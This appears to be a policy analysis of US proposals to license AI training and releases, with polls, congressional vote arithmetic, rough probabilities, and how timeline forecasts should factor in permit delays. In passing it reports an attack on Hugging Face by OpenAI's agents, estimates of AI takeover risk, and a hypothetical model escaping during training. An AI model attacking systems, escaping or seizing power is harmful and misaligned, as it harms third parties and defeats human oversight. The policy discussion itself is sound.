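### Support rises and falls, 2023 to 2025

Senators from both parties were receptive in May 2023 when OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable AI. That September, the leaders of the subcommittee that heard him, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a licence from an independent oversight body.

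Support then faded. Congress passed no licensing law in 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Trump revoked President Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing their models would be disastrous for American leadership. The House voted that month to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate later removed the provision 99 to 1. Even Hawley and Blumenthal dropped the licence from their 2025 bill, which would instead make developers take part in federal tests.

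### Why the White House chose a voluntary process

The idea of government permits came back after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. According to a news article that the advocacy group Encode reposted, the White House then considered requiring approval before a model's release, which its adviser Kevin Hassett compared to the process for "an FDA drug".

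The same article describes the objections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the US has traditionally punished harm from computing after it happens. He also thought that requiring approval could violate the constitutional ban on "prior restraint", which means requiring official permission before publication. Neil Chilson, a former technology official at the Federal Trade Commission, expected approval to create a false sense of security. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that a barrier to release would not restrict internal use of the models and would delay independent experts' access to them.

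Some of these arguments are weaker against a training permit. Toner's argument is a reason to check models earlier. The free-speech argument is probably weaker too, because a company that wants to start a training run has not yet published anything.

A binding order would also have been legally doubtful. A president can't forbid companies to release a product unless Congress has given him the power, so the White House would have had to rely on a stretched reading of some older law. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had just signed voluntary testing agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, which gave officials early access to models without a lawsuit. The legal doubts, these agreements and Trump's dislike of AI regulation probably explain why the June order was voluntary. Ten days later, the government used export controls against Anthropic's models anyway. Bullock calls this a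 de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company, and argues that Congress should write proper rules.

### How the summer's incidents changed positions

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and later security incidents put much more pressure on Republicans. By September, Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a power to block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, under the proposal, companies could have challenged decisions in federal court and would have had a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. But the talks were a notable change for Cruz, who had cancelled a committee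 session on AI before the August recess.

The companies' own calls for a slowdown helped supporters of regulation, because opponents could no longer say that only outsiders were worried. But the companies wanted much less than Sanders. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts his proposed permanent ban on superintelligence with OpenAI's idea of raising limits on AI as safety methods improve. Some safety advocates also hesitated. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

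The White House Accord of 29 September then gave Republicans an alternative to legislation. Six companies agreed to outside safety assessments and stronger internal controls, with no stated consequences for not complying, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Congress went into the elections without agreeing on a law.

### What voters support

Large majorities support checks before release, according to polls. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in July, 89% of American adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial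 intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds also favoured a government-designed safety test.

An older survey came closest to asking about approval before release. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of adults agreed that AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe" before release, and 12% disagreed. The question didn't specify who would judge the proof, so someone who wanted companies to certify their own models could also have agreed.

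People seem less sure that they want a government agency to decide. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% of respondents named independent experts among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 33% named a new federal agency similar to the FDA. Yet 74% of voters in another autumn poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The word "bipartisan" and the other choices on Navigator Research's list may each explain part of the difference.

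None of these results concerns permission to train AI models. Opponents of a training permit could also appeal to worries about China. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), nearly eight in ten people favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better, but 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but faster than in China.

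The summer's incidents seem to have made AI a more important issue to voters without changing many minds about it. In May, before the incidents, 80% of voters wanted regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In September, 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of innovation. Reuters found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same as a year earlier. But Navigator Research found that the share of people who named AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August and 21% in October, compared with 61% for inflation.

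Republican voters are also more worried about AI than their leaders' positions suggest. About half of them think it is developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and Reuters found that 61% supported stricter regulation. Their views could matter in the new Congress, where any binding law will need Republican votes.

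### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027 they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, with three House seats undecided.

A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can usually prevent a vote by continuing the debate, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 senators agree to end the debate. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto. The table assumes that every member votes.

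| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | Republicans needed if one Democrat in ten refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 57 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 17 |

A moderate bill could realistically win four Republican senators, possibly including Hawley. Winning eleven would mean persuading a quarter of the Senate's Republicans. If six Democrats refused to support it, the bill would need 17 Republicans, or nearly two in five, to defy a president of their own party.

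Senate Democrats could vote to abolish the filibuster, but that wouldn't help much while Trump is president, because they would still need 67 votes to override his veto. Ending it would matter more under a president who supported the bill.

Trump could change his mind. An analysis in the National Law Review suggests a poor election result might lead his administration and Republicans in Congress to reconsider their resistance. Some Republicans have already moved away from him on AI. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) lists Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, among the loudest supporters of state regulation. But Trump responded to the summer's incidents with only a voluntary agreement.

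### Democrats disagree about licensing

The Democrats have no agreed position on permits. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill in January, since bills expire at the end of each Congress. Wilkins reports that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also promoting the bill and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". According to Wilkins, it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will agree.

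Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, will probably be the most important senator on this issue. The National Law Review describes her framework as a set of enforceable safety standards, with independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. A permit bill would probably have to pass through her committee, which might well replace the permits with audits. Other Democrats have proposed a federal charter for AI companies, similar to the ones banks need, which would be closer to a general licence than to a training permit.

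*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a range of proposals. Representative Ro Khanna wants to prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place. Ted Lieu wants companies to be able to shut down their systems, and officials to be able to order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a seat in the House and plans to push for safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for violations. Neither his plan nor SB 1047 includes a permit requirement.

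The FRONTIER Act has a better chance than any of these because it already has supporters in both parties, but Democrats may now try to strengthen it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The new House majority could pass her version easily, but each change that loses a Republican vote makes it harder to reach 60 in the Senate.

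The election result doesn't settle the argument among Democrats. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring, but the question combined the two issues. The more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed restrict data centres, which many people oppose because of noise and electricity prices. Mills and Curi report that potential Democratic candidates for president in 2028 have nearly quadrupled their posts on X about technology since January, and that data centres and phone bans in schools are the most common technology topics in their press releases. A candidate can oppose data centres without taking a position on training permits.

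### The chances of four federal laws

The estimates below are rough guesses and cover federal laws enacted before 20 January 2029. Each estimate includes the measures in the rows above it.

| New federal law | Chance, if the previous step happens | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing or outside audits of frontier models | – | 40% |
| Also a power to block or suspend a release | 60% | 24% |
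| Also official approval before every covered release | 20% | 5% |
| Also permission before each large training run | 40% | 2% |

A testing law is the most likely to pass because Cantwell, Trahan and many Republicans want some version of it, and because Trump could present it as an extension of his Accord. Its chance is still below half because Congress often fails to pass even popular bills. The National Law Review predicts that many AI proposals will fail before the 2028 elections and says chip export controls and online safety for children have the best odds.

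A power to block releases is fairly likely to accompany compulsory testing, since the FRONTIER Act and the Thune-Cruz talks both included something similar. The probability drops most at the third step, because every developer would then have to wait for a decision, which Trump's June order expressly did not authorise. The last step has a higher chance, given the third, because a Congress willing to go that far would probably start from the Sanders-Casar bill, which seems to cover development as well as release.

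The chance of a training permit should rise after 2029. If there is a 35% chance that Democrats then control the White House and both houses of Congress, and a 15% chance that with that control they would pass a permit law within two years, this adds about 5 percentage points, for a total of roughly 7% by the end of 2030. The 15% may be too low, because Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, has moved towards tougher regulation. But parties often become more cautious about restricting an industry once they are responsible for the economy.

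### Routes around an ordinary bill

**Must-pass bills.** Congress can attach a measure to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill in January 2021. But party leaders have to agree on what to attach. So far they have chosen restrictions on chip exports, which the House leaders of both parties support adding to this year's defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Compulsory testing might pass this way in 2027 or 2028. A training permit would be much harder to attach, because it would need a new agency or a large expansion of an existing one, and several committees would want a say.

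**State law.** Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states, so states may act before Congress does. California matters most because so many developers are based there. Walters (2026) reports in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* that Newsom is willing to call a special session of the legislature on AI. But Newsom leaves office in January, and the state's budget depends heavily on taxes from people who are getting rich from AI. His successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to risk some of that revenue to make developers wait for permits.

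Congress is now less likely to override state laws, and voters don't want it to. The AI Policy Institute found that 70% of voters wanted states to keep some authority over AI, while 16% would bar them from regulating it. The Trump administration could still challenge a state permit law in court, and Bullock doubts that states have the capacity to run complex technical programmes for AI companies. A state could more easily copy Illinois's audit requirement. New York has instead chosen a moratorium on data centres, which could limit training without requiring officials to judge models.

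A president could try to impose something like permits without Congress. If officials applied the theory behind June's export controls on Anthropic to models in training, they could hold up a run at any company whose research staff included foreign nationals. Courts might reject this, since Bullock thinks even the June decision may be legally questionable. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, but only to require reports on training. The next president could cancel any such measure.

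An accident could lead to permits for AI training, as disasters did for drugs in the United States. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe before selling them. An application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object within 60 days. Congress required explicit approval only in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

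An AI disaster might have a faster effect, because the bills already exist. A new group of more than two dozen House members from both parties plans to investigate serious AI incidents and advise Congress on its response, according to Lau and colleagues. If there is a 5% chance of an AI accident that kills many Americans before 2029, and a 30% chance that Congress then requires training permits, the chance of a permit law by this route is 1.5%, which is most of the 2% in the table. But Congress would choose a rule to suit the accident. A model that escaped during training would be a strong argument for training permits, while a terrorist's use of a released model would more likely lead Congress to require approval before release.

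### Europe, Britain and China

The EU is unlikely to require training permits soon, since its members are still arguing about the threshold for mere notification. In Britain, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before winning the 2024 election, but it has not yet turned them into law. China could introduce permits faster than either, because it already registers public AI services and its government doesn't have to win over an opposition party. A model law that Chinese scholars published in 2023 would have required permits to develop types of AI on an official list. The government has not adopted it, and probably won't want to slow its own developers while they try to catch up with American ones.

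## How forecasts of advanced AI treat permits

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can be conditional or all-things-considered. A conditional forecast gives a date under some assumption, such as that nobody deliberately slows development. An all-things-considered forecast gives the date the forecaster expects after allowing for laws, wars, accidents and anything else that might intervene. Only an all-things-considered forecast should account for the chance of a permit law.

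A forecast that assumes no slowdown and one that allows for a slowdown can give different dates even when the forecasters agree. Suppose two forecasters agree that, without a slowdown, a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by January 2029, and that each year around that date adds 10 percentage points to the chance. They also agree that there is an even chance of a slowdown that starts well before then and delays the milestone by three years. The forecaster who assumes no slowdown publishes a median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%) of January 2029, and the one who allows for it publishes mid-2030. A reader might mistake the 18-month gap for a disagreement about the technology. A reader who took the later date and added more time for regulation would count the slowdown twice.

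A conditional forecast is impossible to grade if its condition fails. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 if the government doesn't pause large training runs. If Congress paused them in 2027 and the milestone hadn't arrived by 2030, nobody could tell whether the forecaster had been right.

### What the main forecasts assume

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, clarified that its forecasts now describe what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group acknowledged that it had "previously not been very clear" about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would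 be none. It's therefore hard to know whether its older dates allow for such slowdowns.

The group thinks a conditional forecast is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are, so its August dates don't account for the probability of permits or the delay they would cause. That seems sensible for a legislator, who needs to know what would happen without a law before deciding whether to pass one. The forecast is less useful to someone planning a career or a data centre.

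The table gives the dates by which each forecaster in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an "Automated Coder". An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
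| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The group calls these forecasts "all-things-considered", meaning that each forecaster has adjusted the output of the group's model for technical problems the model leaves out, such as data shortages and unknown errors. The label is confusing because the forecasts still assume that nobody slows development down.

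In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The word "substantial" makes this condition looser than August's. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining means development is no longer quite as fast as technically feasible, but the delay may not count as a substantial slowdown. A law requiring a 90-day wait before every large run probably would count as one.

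Other forecasters stated similar conditions that month. In the LessWrong post *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) predicted AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by February 2029, "absent any pacing". According to Patel's summary, which thezvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

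Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He hopes for better odds than that, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

The best-known question about general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many volunteers, is when someone will build, test and publicly announce the first such system. A permit law that delayed the announcement would change the correct answer, so forecasters ought to allow for one. But each forecaster submits a single distribution of dates, which doesn't show how likely they thought a law was or how much delay they expected. The same applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel when it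 forecasts a real event and the question states no condition.

Surveys of researchers can fall in between. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told them to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents could reasonably have read that as ruling out a long government pause but not a 60-day review, though they may not all have read it the same way.

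In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when a developer could afford that much. That date depends on chip prices, better algorithms and how much developers are willing to spend. The forecast is closer to a conditional one, because a developer might be able to afford a training run before it can legally start it. The simplest way to include a permit would be to add the wait for the permit to the date when the run becomes affordable.

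The AI Futures Project could represent a permit requirement in more detail, as a wait before each simulated training run. Its forecasting model now simulates the training run of the leading AI system, because better software helps only after a developer has trained a system with it. The group says this lets it predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

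### Adding a permit to a conditional forecast

To turn a conditional forecast into one that allows for permits, a forecaster needs four more inputs: the chance that a permit law passes, the date it takes effect, the share of leading training runs it covers, and the delay it adds.

In the simplest case, the law takes effect early, covers every leading developer and causes a single fixed lag. Let F(t) be the chance that the milestone arrives by date t without the law, p the chance of the law, and d the delay. The chance that the milestone arrives by date t is then

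(1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(t − d).

This is a mixture, or weighted average, of a forecast without the law and a forecast with it.

Halstead's August forecast gives a 50% chance by January 2029 and 60% by January 2030, so probability accrues at 10 points a year just after his median. Suppose it also did so in the years before, and that there is a 20% chance of a law that causes a two-year lag. By late May 2029, the chance of an Automated Coder is 54% without the law and 34% with it, so the overall chance is

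0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 34% = 50%.

The median has moved by 0.4 years, or about five months, which is the 20% chance of the law multiplied by the two-year delay.

That shortcut works only when probability rises at a steady rate. Halstead's forecast rises from 10% in January 2027 to 50% in January 2029, or 20 points a year. If it rises evenly, a two-year lag leaves only a 23% chance by September 2029, and the median moves by eight months instead of five. The later examples still use a steady 10 points a year.

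The correction is usually smaller when forecasters account for developers the law doesn't cover. If there is a 10% chance that the first developer to reach the milestone is outside the law's reach, the chance of a delay falls from 20% to 18%, and the correction falls from 0.4 to 0.36 years. Foreign competitors can reduce the correction much further. If they are seven months behind and don't slow down, a two-year American delay postpones the milestone by only seven months, and the median moves by about six weeks.

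### Early and late laws

A law that takes effect after the milestone is reached can't delay it. The table shows how much the same 20% chance of a two-year lag shifts a January 2029 median, depending on when the law would take effect.

| Law takes effect | Median moves by |
|---|---|
| May 2027 or earlier | 4.8 months |
| January 2028 | 3 months |
| July 2028 | 1.5 months |
| January 2029 or later | 0 |

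If the law starts in January 2028, there is a 40% chance that the milestone has already arrived. If it hasn't, the law holds it back for two years. Even a law that takes effect in January 2029 (the last row) affects the later part of the forecast. The date by which the milestone has a 60% chance of having arrived moves from January to April 2030.

A permit requirement would hardly change Kokotajlo's median of November 2027, because the new Congress meets in January 2027 and would have only ten months to pass a law and set up an agency. The law might even bring the milestone forward slightly if developers hurried to start their runs before the requirement took effect.

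So far, the delay has been a fixed lag. If permits slow the growth rate instead, the delay is longer for more distant milestones. The next table compares a single three-month lag with the earlier results for a three-month review of each six-month generation. In those results, growth is a third slower if progress stops during the review, and a sixth slower if half of it continues.

| Time from the law's start to the milestone, without the law | Single lag | Growth a sixth slower | Growth a third slower |
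|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| 3 years | 3 months | 7.2 months | 18 months |
| 10 years | 3 months | 2 years | 5 years |

Permits therefore matter much more to someone who expects advanced AI in the 2040s than to someone who expects it in 2028. The ten-year figures assume that the law stays in force and covers the leading runs for the whole decade, which is doubtful with a fixed compute threshold.

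### How progress and regulation affect each other

The mixture formula unrealistically uses the same chance of a law whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Rapid progress alarms voters and politicians, and so do accidents, which are more likely to be serious once models are very capable. But FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, thinks longer timelines give governments more opportunities to intervene before AI becomes dangerous. So fast progress may raise the chance of a law in any given year while leaving fewer years to pass one.

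Suppose that without a law the milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034. The overall chance of a law is 20%, and the law would delay the milestone by two years.

| Chance of a law if progress is fast | Chance of a law if progress is slow | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 35% | 5% | 32.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 47.5% |

The average delay is 0.4 years in every row, but the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 varies by 15 percentage points. A forecaster who is right about the overall chance of a law could therefore still be badly wrong about the next few years.

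Forecasts can also influence regulation. Vice President JD Vance read the forecast *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the forecast's publisher proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The 2027 forecast assumes no slowdown, so it is consistent with the plan's 2040 goal. If the forecast helped persuade governments to adopt the plan, that assumption would no longer hold.

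### The size of the correction today

The case for a small correction is that a permit law is unlikely to pass soon. With the earlier rough estimate of a 2% chance before January 2029, a two-year delay would move a median forecast near that date by about two weeks, or less if the law came late in the period. With the estimate of 7% by the end of 2030, the same delay would move the median for a milestone some years after that by about seven weeks. If the law caused only a single three-month delay, the shifts would be about two days and six days.

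Technical disagreements are far larger. The main difference between ronbodkin's model and the AI Futures Project's is how quickly AI learns to judge whether a promising test result will be valuable in practice. When ronbodkin uses the AI Futures Project's faster rate, the forecast date moves 20 months earlier, from February 2029 to June 2027.

New evidence can move forecasts even further. In November, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. METR's report was the biggest reason for the group's new forecasts. thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat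 under 50%, and expects longer timelines if laboratories or governments act together to limit progress.

Permits could matter more if forecasts of rapid progress are wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict those forecasts. From June to October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. If Naam is right, the milestones are further away, so Congress has more time to pass a law and the effects of slower growth have more time to accumulate.

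The case for a larger correction is that politics changed in 2026 and some AI companies now want a slower pace. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay on pacing lists five parts that AI legislation should include, and that OpenAI has suggested using its perplexity measure to help pace the frontier. A law or an agreement between companies could slow development without requiring permits. If there is a 30% chance that such a law or agreement delays the milestone by a year, the median moves by 0.3 years, or almost four months.

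A small chance of a very long delay can also change a forecast. Suppose the median date for a milestone is January 2029, and there is then a 10% chance that governments delay it until 2040. The average date becomes more than a year later, and the median nearly seven months later. Extending the delay to 2060 would not move the median any further, because the delayed milestone would arrive after the median date in either case.

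The companies' requests are better evidence for moderate limits than for a delay that long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks many years of slower progress are needed to make the risk very small. But he quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A correction of a few weeks at most therefore seems right for permits alone before 2029. A forecast that allows for every kind of deliberate slowdown should probably be several months later than one that allows for none.
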